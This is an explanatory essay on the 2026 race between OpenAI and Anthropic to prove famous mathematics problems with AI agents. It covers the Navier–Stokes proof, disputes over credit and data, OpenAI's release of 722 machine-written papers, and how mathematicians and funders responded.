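OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave groups of AI agents different versions of each Millennium problem, along with some easier problems. One of these was whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, which is generally a harder question than the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had answered. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that such blow-up is possible.

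OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave the agents the Euler proof. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes therefore lasted at most about 38 hours. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

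The agents produced about 130 billion *tokens*, or short pieces of text, while solving Navier–Stokes, and about 300 billion across all the problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, priced the larger figure at $15 million, using what OpenAI charges customers for its GPT-6 Astra model. This works out at $50 per million tokens, so Navier–Stokes alone would cost

130,000 × $50 = $6.5 million.

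NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) gives a cost range of $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. OpenAI's true cost is uncertain because it doesn't pay its own list prices and the internal model may need more computing than Astra.

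### What an unreliable rumour can convey

The rumour changed as it spread. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from the time, includes an account by Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI, who tried to trace the rumour. He heard first that Anthropic had solved one Millennium problem, then two, and later that the problem was the Hodge conjecture instead of Navier–Stokes. None of the people spreading it at OpenAI could name a source outside the company. According to a version on X that received 3.4 million views, Claude had solved Navier–Stokes and experts were already reviewing the proof. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved any Millennium problem, and Anthropic had no official part in their work.

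Even so, acting on such a rumour could make sense. Under the rule for entering a race, with the same prizes as before, a project is worth q[100f + 10(1 − f)] − c, where q is the chance of solving the problem, f is the chance of being first and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a lab thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of solving any one of the six open Millennium problems, and an attempt at each costs 3. It then hears that a rival's AI has solved two of them, but not which two.

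The lab thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rumour is true. If it is, each problem has a one-in-three chance of being among the two, and the lab would give itself a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem that a similar system had already solved. Its new estimate for each problem is

q = 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × (⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.02) = 0.068.

| Situation (invented numbers) | q | f | Expected value |
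|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six problems before the rumour | 0.02 | 1 | −1 |
| Any of the six after the rumour | 0.068 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Navier–Stokes after the lab's own Euler proof | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.5 |

A rumour that the lab considers probably false is enough to make each attempt just worth making, even though it also halves the lab's chance of being first. Once the search has begun, the lab's own results are much better evidence than the rumour. The Euler proof makes Navier–Stokes far more attractive than the other five problems, so the lab moves its agents to it, and whether the rumour was right no longer matters much.

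The false part of the rumour did make OpenAI underestimate its lead, because no rival had a proof of Navier–Stokes. With f at 1, the value in the last row of the table would be 27, and the lab would have had less reason to hurry.

This is unusually good evidence that one frontier lab's work can change what another researches, because the company that changed course has said why. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it tried the problems because of rumours about Anthropic's models and "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI's second stated reason is that it had a new model that was doing much better on its tests. In August its researcher Noam Brown had said that OpenAI had solved no Millennium problems "yet" and that it could use much more computing on each attempt. OpenAI would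 probably have tried again soon anyway, so the rumours seem to have affected when it tried and perhaps how much computing it used.

Other people were also close to solving Navier–Stokes. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Within hours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers, Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology and two colleagues announced a singularity in the Euler equations without an outside force. They had worked on it for much of the year with a different kind of neural network, but part of the rigorous argument was still missing. Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for mathematical AI, thought that someone with an ordinary budget would have solved Navier–Stokes within a few months. If he is right, OpenAI gained a lead of a few months by spending millions.

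Norbert Wiener reckoned that knowing an answer exists is about half the work. That knowledge is more useful to a company with AI agents, because it can start a large search the same day without hiring anyone or persuading a specialist to change fields. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw may now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, listed a smaller mathematical example. On 31 August 2026 a researcher named Stadlmann improved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers from 246 to 240, and by 4 September several AI companies were racing to announce improvements of their own.

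### Did drafts in Codex help OpenAI?

Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex throughout the project. When he learned that OpenAI's proof also used a smooth outside force, he saw "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else working that way (Live Science). He said he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts and got no answer. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used them and that he wasn't accusing anyone. Two weeks later he told NPR there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that OpenAI had known more about the work than it admitted, but that those who knew could have been the agents rather than people.

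OpenAI said on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes an OpenAI statement from the next day that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. El Espectador's *El matemático atrapado entre OpenAI y Anthropic por un problema matemático* adds that OpenAI ruled out any influence from user input after 3 July.

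If that date is correct, the Euler proof of 15 August can't have reached the model through training. The second statement doesn't cover drafts from the ten months before 3 July. Those drafts came from the slower part of the project, but they may have shown that the pair were following Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI's agents could also have arrived at the same method in other ways. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow an outside force, and OpenAI assigned groups of agents to those versions. The agents could search a saved copy of the internet, where they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. A hint about the method could also have reached OpenAI by word of mouth, although the company says it realised only later whose work the rumour was about.

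The proofs haven't settled the matter. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, said at a press briefing that its Euler proof was completely different from the pair's but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Altman thought the approaches looked different. Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof was closer to a second Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had found but not published. The similarity could be a sign of a leak, or just of how few good ways there are to attack the problem.

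The public evidence favours OpenAI on whether the August drafts were used to train the model, but nearly all of it comes from OpenAI itself. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University proposes that mathematicians demand a full record of the agents, prompts, dates and training data. OpenAI could give this record to an independent reviewer without publishing its model. The record would also help mathematicians judge how much of the work the agents did alone. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said that the proof had needed "very little human input", but OpenAI's account describes staff choosing the problems, moving the agents and sharing ideas between groups. Bubeck says his team didn't know enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics.

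### The offer that left out a co-author

The two sides largely agree on what OpenAI offered Buckmaster on 6 September. OpenAI would let him and Alpöge publish first and would say publicly that they deserved the $1 million prize. Buckmaster could also have computing time, or be lead author of a rewritten paper on OpenAI's proof. Bubeck had made contact because he believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, and he learned on the call that they had solved Euler.

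Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck replies that he was talking about the paper on OpenAI's proof, and that he never tried to take Alpöge's name off the pair's own work. He thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the OpenAI paper, and he didn't know how to give the pair access to an internal OpenAI model without also giving it to a competitor. He says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic.

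Bubeck's explanation is plausible, since the offers Buckmaster describes also concern the Navier–Stokes paper. A company has good reasons not to show unreleased technology to a rival's employee. But the offer would still have given Buckmaster credit for a famous result only if he left out the person he had worked with for a year. Peter Sarnak of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whom Buckmaster phoned that day, said he had never heard of such a negotiation. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by writing its own paper and letting the pair publish when they were ready.

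At the end of the call, Buckmaster said he might go public, and Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he meant that it would be unwise to make unfounded accusations, and he has apologised for his choice of words.

### What the hurry cost

Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable but published early instead. Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper could "only be described as AI slop". OpenAI's paper is 166 pages long, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR found it very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

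Hill and Stein found that races between structural biologists led to less accurate protein structures. The Lean proof checker prevented a similar loss of accuracy in the Navier–Stokes work, because a proof that passes its check is correct even if it was written in a hurry. Time was saved on explaining the proof instead, which other mathematicians now have to do.

On 3 September, two days before OpenAI's agents finished, Tao used Navier–Stokes as an example to warn that a company could run an enormous private search that answers a question but adds almost nothing to the field. Problems like Navier–Stokes are useful to mathematicians partly because people invent new methods while failing to solve them. The loss may be smaller in this case than Tao feared, since the main idea came from people and was already in print, and versions A and B are still unsolved.

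### Unpublished work in a rival's tool

Buckmaster had to rely on OpenAI's promises about his drafts, much as the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre relied on Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and that personal account holders can opt out. According to Live Science, it is unclear which terms applied to Buckmaster, who paid for his group's tools from his research funds.

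A researcher who knows the terms may still not know what they mean in practice. Willison complains that AI companies say they use data to improve their models without explaining how. A model might repeat a distinctive passage from its training data, which would be an obvious leak. Or it might only become a little better at a certain kind of argument, which would be almost impossible for an outsider, and perhaps even the company, to detect.

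Stricter data terms would not have prevented this race, because OpenAI heard about the project through gossip and had the model, computing power and money to act on it. Even if a researcher stops a supplier from training on a draft, the supplier can still work on the same problem.

Buckmaster still uses Anthropic's tools and has access to Codex, but he told CNBC in October that he keeps ideas he considers original out of them (NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*). He is giving up a productive way of working, since his best month of progress came from working on original ideas with AI. He also worries that grant reviewers may use chatbots to summarise confidential proposals, which would expose the ideas of applicants who had never used an AI tool. He offered no evidence that a lab had exploited a proposal this way, but funders could easily reduce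 the risk by telling reviewers which tools they may use.

Researchers can also choose a contract that rules out training, and keep dated drafts that would at least help them prove priority. For some tasks they can run an open-weights model on their own computers, although the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. They can also publish sooner, with less explanation, or talk to fewer people. Tao thinks the incentives now favour keeping promising ideas secret, which would reverse a long tradition of openness in mathematics. Secrecy would have protected Buckmaster and Alpöge better than any data setting, but they could begin only because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method before completing the work.

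### A year of rival results

The Navier–Stokes proof came in the middle of a rapid exchange of results between OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | Disproof of a conjecture about equal distances between points |
| 10 July | OpenAI | Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture |
| 19 July | Anthropic | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
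| About 1 August | OpenAI | Results on ten long-standing problems |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis |
| Early September | Anthropic | Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes proof |
| October | OpenAI | Hundreds of mathematics papers |
| 20 November | Anthropic | Computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

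The May result concerned Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the main conjecture about the answer. In July, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, a model that OpenAI had already released to the public proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in an hour.

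Nine days later Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* notes that the model was at work during the football World Cup final. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). A counterexample like this is easy for rivals to trust because anybody can check it by substitution.

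OpenAI's ten results at the start of August covered subjects from sphere packing to quantum games. The company used an early version of Astra and spent at most about $2,000 on each problem at list prices. The results came a few days after Anthropic had published work on cryptography, and Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, called them OpenAI's "turn to flex". He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve at that price.

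According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported that it solved five within a day. Some commentators concluded that Astra was not much better than models people could already use. OpenAI hadn't run the obvious comparison of giving its older model the same problems and budget.

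But Alpöge knew which problems an AI could solve, an advantage OpenAI lacked. Suppose a lab tries 100 problems at $2,000 each and solves ten, spending $20,000 per solution. A rival that tries only those ten and solves five spends $4,000 per solution. In this invented example, the list of solved problems cuts the rival's cost per solution by 80 per cent, even if it contains no hint about the proofs. Fable's five solutions therefore show that it could do some of the same mathematics, but not that Anthropic would have found the ten problems as cheaply.

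The results affected individual researchers too. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of one of the ten results in 2016, had always intended to return to the problem. A month before the announcement, he had tried it with GPT-5.5 and made little progress. Other mathematicians complained about credit. A month before Buckmaster's complaint, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing result relied on a paper of his from 2016 and that OpenAI was "running roughshod" over earlier work.

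Anthropic's next result began when an employee asked Claude to make a serious attempt at proving the *Riemann hypothesis*, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out (Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026)). The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Claude failed to prove it but raised the proportion of those zeros known to be on the line. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Claude coordinated about 60 agents for a day and a half and used 31 million tokens, about 1/4,000 of what OpenAI later used for Navier–Stokes.

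In November Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis and checked the argument in Lean. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that the work ran from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the general approach, adapting a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and Claude supplied the decisive steps. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, because a machine-written version in ordinary mathematical language had passed 250,000 pages.

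OpenAI had also published progress on the Riemann hypothesis in October, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. That can't have given Anthropic the idea, since Claude had been working on the problem in the summer and Alpöge had been planning for it since he was a student. It may have made Alpöge hurry, though he doesn't say so. He does acknowledge a different influence in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, where he praises OpenAI's "good taste" in mathematics and says its earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall".

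The best-documented reactions are OpenAI's search after the rumour and Alpöge's test of the ten problems, because in both cases the people involved said what had prompted them. Most of the other dates in the table are weak evidence of influence, since both companies' models were improving anyway.

### Why AI labs do mathematics

The labs mostly give scientific reasons. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says that many of its researchers used to be scientists or mathematicians and "genuinely care" about discovery (Hindustan Times). Anthropic presented its work on Fermat's Last Theorem as a step towards making all of mathematics easy to check. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, expects models to become exceptional scientists because so much of science combines engineering with mathematics. These motives are probably sincere, but they don't explain why a company would need to be first.

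OpenAI said it released the Navier–Stokes proof to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, which also advertises its next model. A famous problem is good for publicity because people who can't follow the proof still understand that experts had failed to find one.

The timing of the Riemann proof raised similar suspicions because Alpöge published it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation. He said the work had come together the previous Sunday and that he had to respect a constraint, which he didn't describe. An announcement before the share sale would have been more useful for raising money, so the timing is weak evidence of a financial motive.

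OpenAI spent several times the value of the prize and said it didn't intend to claim it, so prize money can't have been its reason. The larger commercial hope is that AI labs can sell research models to companies and laboratories, or sell the discoveries those models make. Isomorphic Labs already has 17 potential drugs in development. A proof about idealised fluids has no immediate commercial use, but it may persuade customers that the same model can help with their own problems.

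Hindustan Times suggests that the strongest motive is to improve the models themselves. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Mathematics suits this method because Lean can check a proof without a human expert. An unsolved problem is especially useful, since the model can't have memorised the answer, but it has to be within reach. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, then 1,000 attempts give it a

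1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

chance of producing at least one proof to learn from. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, it will almost certainly learn nothing.

It isn't yet clear how much such training helps with other work. In preliminary work, researchers led by Yong Liu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University found that a model trained on questions about protein folding also improved at spatial and general reasoning. If mathematics has the same effect, a lab may recover the cost of the computing it uses on proofs through better products. But a lab can train on a proof without publishing it, and the proof is just as useful for training if a rival found it first. So although the training motive is a good explanation for why labs try hundreds of unsolved problems, it doesn't explain well why OpenAI raced to finish Navier–Stokes.

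## OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers: how a field and its funders responded

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once. An unreleased AI model had produced nearly all of the work. Mathematicians had to decide which papers to trust, which of their own projects still made sense, and what they could ask of a company that might soon do it again. They had begun organising months before, and a week before the papers appeared, a group of them had published rules for releasing such results.

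### What OpenAI released

OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 "result families". A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Qubit's *A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems because it was already getting top marks on existing mathematics tests.

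Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, whereas about 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. If each family answered one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems. The true figure could be higher, because a family may cover several problems, or lower, because some results are only partial.

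The most discussed result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model showed in October that none has a real part above 7/8. If θ is the upper limit on the real parts, the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x grows roughly like x^θ. For x = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴ when θ is 7/8 and 10⁸ when θ is 1/2. Nobody had ruled out a θ of 1, which would allow errors almost as large as x. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human would have won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, for the October result (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

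Other papers present a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate answers to certain problems, and a solution to a 1940s question about operator algebras. None solves any of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 papers, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*), but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

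The 17 papers, about 2 per cent of the total, are only those in which somebody found a fault within a day. OpenAI had checked 162 main results in Lean, a little over 40 per cent of all the main results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the others to be correct or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. If each of the roughly 210 unchecked main results had a 5 per cent chance of a serious error, about ten would be wrong, and mathematicians would have to read all 210 to find out which.

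### When hundreds of results arrive together

When somebody solves one problem, other specialists can usually move to their next-best project. Suppose a mathematician has five possible projects, worth 20, 18, 17, 15 and 6 on some scale. If an AI lab solves the first, she can switch to the second and lose only 2. If the lab solves the first four on the same day, she is left with the one worth 6 and loses 14. That project is also less attractive than it was, because the lab may solve it next month.

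The other difficulty is reading the papers. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each one properly, all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. Producing the published results took the equivalent of only about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro, not counting failed attempts, and a company can run many agents at once. Even the guide to the papers is about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just going through the summaries overwhelming.

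Those who did start reading had mixed experiences. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in his own subject, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he saw cited other authors better than before. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, an article carried by Information Age, a mathematician described a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. He said that as a journal editor he would have rejected it.

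Some of the results also went out of date quickly. The October papers included a solution of the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle can sweep out as it turns to point in every direction. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof for every number of dimensions. In November, Alpöge and Claude's Lean-checked proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the result about zeros above 7/8. The earlier papers may still contain useful methods, but mathematicians now have some reason to wait before spending weeks on a machine-written paper.

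### Who changed course

Some mathematicians changed their publication plans before OpenAI released its papers. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not name them. Anyone with a nearly finished proof now had a reason to publish at once, because OpenAI might already have solved the same problem. Hindustan Times reported that as rumours of a larger release spread in early October, mathematicians hurried to publish their own AI-assisted work before OpenAI could overtake them. The rush affected the timing of publication more than the choice of research topics, and nobody seems to have counted how many mathematicians took part.

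Most of the evidence about careers is individual testimony. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022 for work on phase transitions, said that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field. Jagran Josh's *Annihilated My Research Area* reports that the papers cover 16 questions he had been working on for years. His account shows how severely a mass release can affect one person's research programme, but not what he will study next.

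The more than 1,000 members of the Association for Human Mathematics have promised to do research entirely without AI, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Wiskundigen slaan alarm*. After the October release, the association urged all mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called the publication a demonstration of power, not scholarship. The pledge may also affect which problems members choose, since someone who has given up AI has a good reason to avoid questions that a rival could answer quickly with it.

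On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, the Israeli start-up doubleAI reported a breakthrough, achieved for less than $2,000, on a problem about networks that had gone 38 years without progress (Ynet's *ההישג המטורף של OpenAI*). A few days earlier, Meta had said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). Neither company could have done its work in response to the October papers, but doubleAI may have chosen its announcement date with them in mind.

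The largest institutional change came in China, where eight mathematical institutions launched an alliance at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 11 October. The Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau leads the alliance, which brings together about 1,000 researchers. They plan to build a Chinese AI model for mathematics and shared computing facilities for mathematicians. They also want to work on formal proofs and on AI systems whose reasoning people can follow (Lianhe Zaobao's *丘成桐牵头成立数学与AI实验室联盟 自主开发中国数学大模型*). Beijing's Haidian district government has promised support (City News Service's *Yau Mathematics and AI Lab Alliance Launched at Tsinghua University*).

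Eight institutions are unlikely to have arranged all this in the five days after OpenAI's release, especially since they presented more than ten results and research directions at the launch. Yau explained that a year earlier he hadn't realised how capable AI was, but watching it solve hard problems over the previous 6 to 12 months had changed his mind. He also thought China had fallen behind American companies, which had hired thousands of scientists, while Chinese efforts remained scattered (UA.News' *Beijing creates mathematicians’ alliance for AI research*). This is good evidence that the American labs' results as a whole changed what these institutions research, but not that the 722 papers did.

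The alliance also plans to use AI differently. In one of its projects, on seven-dimensional spheres, mathematicians used AI to help explore strategies and simplify calculations, and computer algebra to check the exact identities. They devised the proof, checked the results and wrote the paper themselves (IT之家's *丘成桐数学与人工智能实验室联盟在清华大学成立，推动 AI 与数学深度融合*).

AI companies now also fund mathematics. OpenAI promised in October to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results. Google already supports AI research at five mathematical institutions, including Imperial College London and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton (Rives, in *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*). Institutes with tight budgets welcome this money, but taking it may make it harder for them to criticise the companies or to favour questions unrelated to AI.

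### A declaration, a letter and an advisory group

Mathematicians had started to organise well before Navier–Stokes. A conference at Leiden University in September 2025 led to a working group of 16, who published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed.

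Alper and colleagues fear that companies will steer research towards questions that suit machines, whether or not experts consider those questions important. They want mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, remain responsible for correctness, and list only people as authors. They ask funders to consider these values when assessing joint projects with companies, and to support laboratories that are financially independent of industry. They call on governments to pay for public computing to give mathematicians an alternative to commercial systems.

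In the August press release announcing its ten solved problems, OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for the signatories' concerns (Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*). Five weeks later it published the Navier–Stokes proof.

On 11 September, three days after that proof, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". (El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* gives the number as 27.) They objected to companies using open problems to measure their models, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September.

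OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to create an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study and lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Its members are unpaid and can comment publicly, but they have no power over any company's decisions.

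Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' letter, joined the group. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that he expected AI labs to ignore its advice or present it in whatever way suited their publicity, but he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the labs' standards if they refused to explain what better ones would be. A reader of his post, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had cared. Both points seem fair. OpenAI already knew how to cite earlier work, but a published standard makes it much easier for outsiders to say where a company has fallen short.

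### What the group recommended, and what OpenAI did

AGMAI asked mathematicians how labs should release their results, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Under this advice, a mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should follow the usual customs by posting it as a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. If nobody understands the paper yet, the lab has extra duties.

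| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas, even if the model found them independently | Included citations, and promised better ones in future |
| Rewrite proofs in the style of ordinary papers | Mixed results, according to readers |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub page and said it was exploring alternatives |
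| Publish the model's name, prompts, a summary of its reasoning, and the time and cost for each result | Published ten summaries and an average computing figure, but no prompts or model name |
| Check proofs formally as far as possible | Published Lean proofs of 162 main results and promised more |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose them | Gave the number attempted, without a list of the failures |
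| Pay for the work of understanding, and let independent bodies distribute the money | Promised to fund events, without dates |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused |

The attribution rule responds to a common complaint. One of OpenAI's ten August results answered a problem about groups, and the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's press release overlooked two important recent papers. He thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper itself. Tristan Buckmaster expected the October papers to include many cases in which the model had finished work that somebody else had nearly completed. A literature search before release would catch some of these cases, but it can't find unpublished drafts.

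Prompts and failed attempts matter because they show how much the model did. If a person suggests the key idea in the prompt, the proof is less impressive than one the model produces from the question alone. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had proposed some of the October questions itself, because the questions were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If the model chose its own questions, it may have selected ones that were easy for it, so solving 372 of them would be weaker evidence of general ability. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point.

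A proper repository would give each paper a permanent identifier, record later changes and ideally allow comments. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a paper. But it controls the page, and mathematicians who want to build on a proof in ten years need to know they will be able to find it.

AGMAI also wanted independent non-profit bodies to distribute the money for human understanding, because a lab that pays for workshops directly can choose which results people discuss. OpenAI hasn't said whether it will give up that choice. AGMAI called the October release the beginning of a process of human understanding. It did not endorse the results, although Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the group as confirming them.

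### The request that OpenAI refused

In its recommendations, AGMAI first asked labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. It then gave practical advice for labs that continued anyway. OpenAI replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields and release them responsibly.

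A lab does need to find out what a model can do before releasing it, and OpenAI's older mathematics tests had become too easy to be of much use. But OpenAI didn't need to try 4,000 open problems. It could have tested a few hundred, used recently solved problems whose answers were not in the training data, or let outside mathematicians use the model on their own problems under managed access. OpenAI would have learned a good deal about the model from any of these, and left more of the discoveries to other people.

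A strict ban would also have drawbacks. People who need a theorem benefit from having it sooner, whoever controls the computer that proves it. A lab that stopped alone would mostly leave the results to its competitors, which is why AGMAI addressed its request to every lab, but it has no way to enforce an agreement. AGMAI had also ruled out advising OpenAI on how fast to advance its internal mathematical research (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*), so the company could easily treat the request as outside the group's role.

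The strongest reason for wider access is that outsiders can't reproduce the results without the model. Sutherland told Scientific American that until outsiders can do so, people should treat OpenAI's account of using a single agent and a single prompt as unverified. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true whoever wrote it, but it doesn't show how much help the model had.

### Three ways to release a proof

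OpenAI released all the papers at once, leaving most of the checking and explaining to readers. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have started with the papers it had checked in Lean. That would have kept the three withdrawn papers out of circulation and given readers a shorter list. Other people might have duplicated some of the unchecked results before they came out, but OpenAI could have limited that by publishing a list of the problems.

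OpenAI took a more cautious approach on 26 October with a result on the Yang–Mills problem, one of the five remaining Millennium problems. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe fundamental particles, and its predictions match experiments, but mathematicians want proof that the theory is well defined. The full problem also requires proof of a "mass gap", a minimum energy above that of empty space. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists. A committee of five physicists is holding the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced that the proof is correct (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

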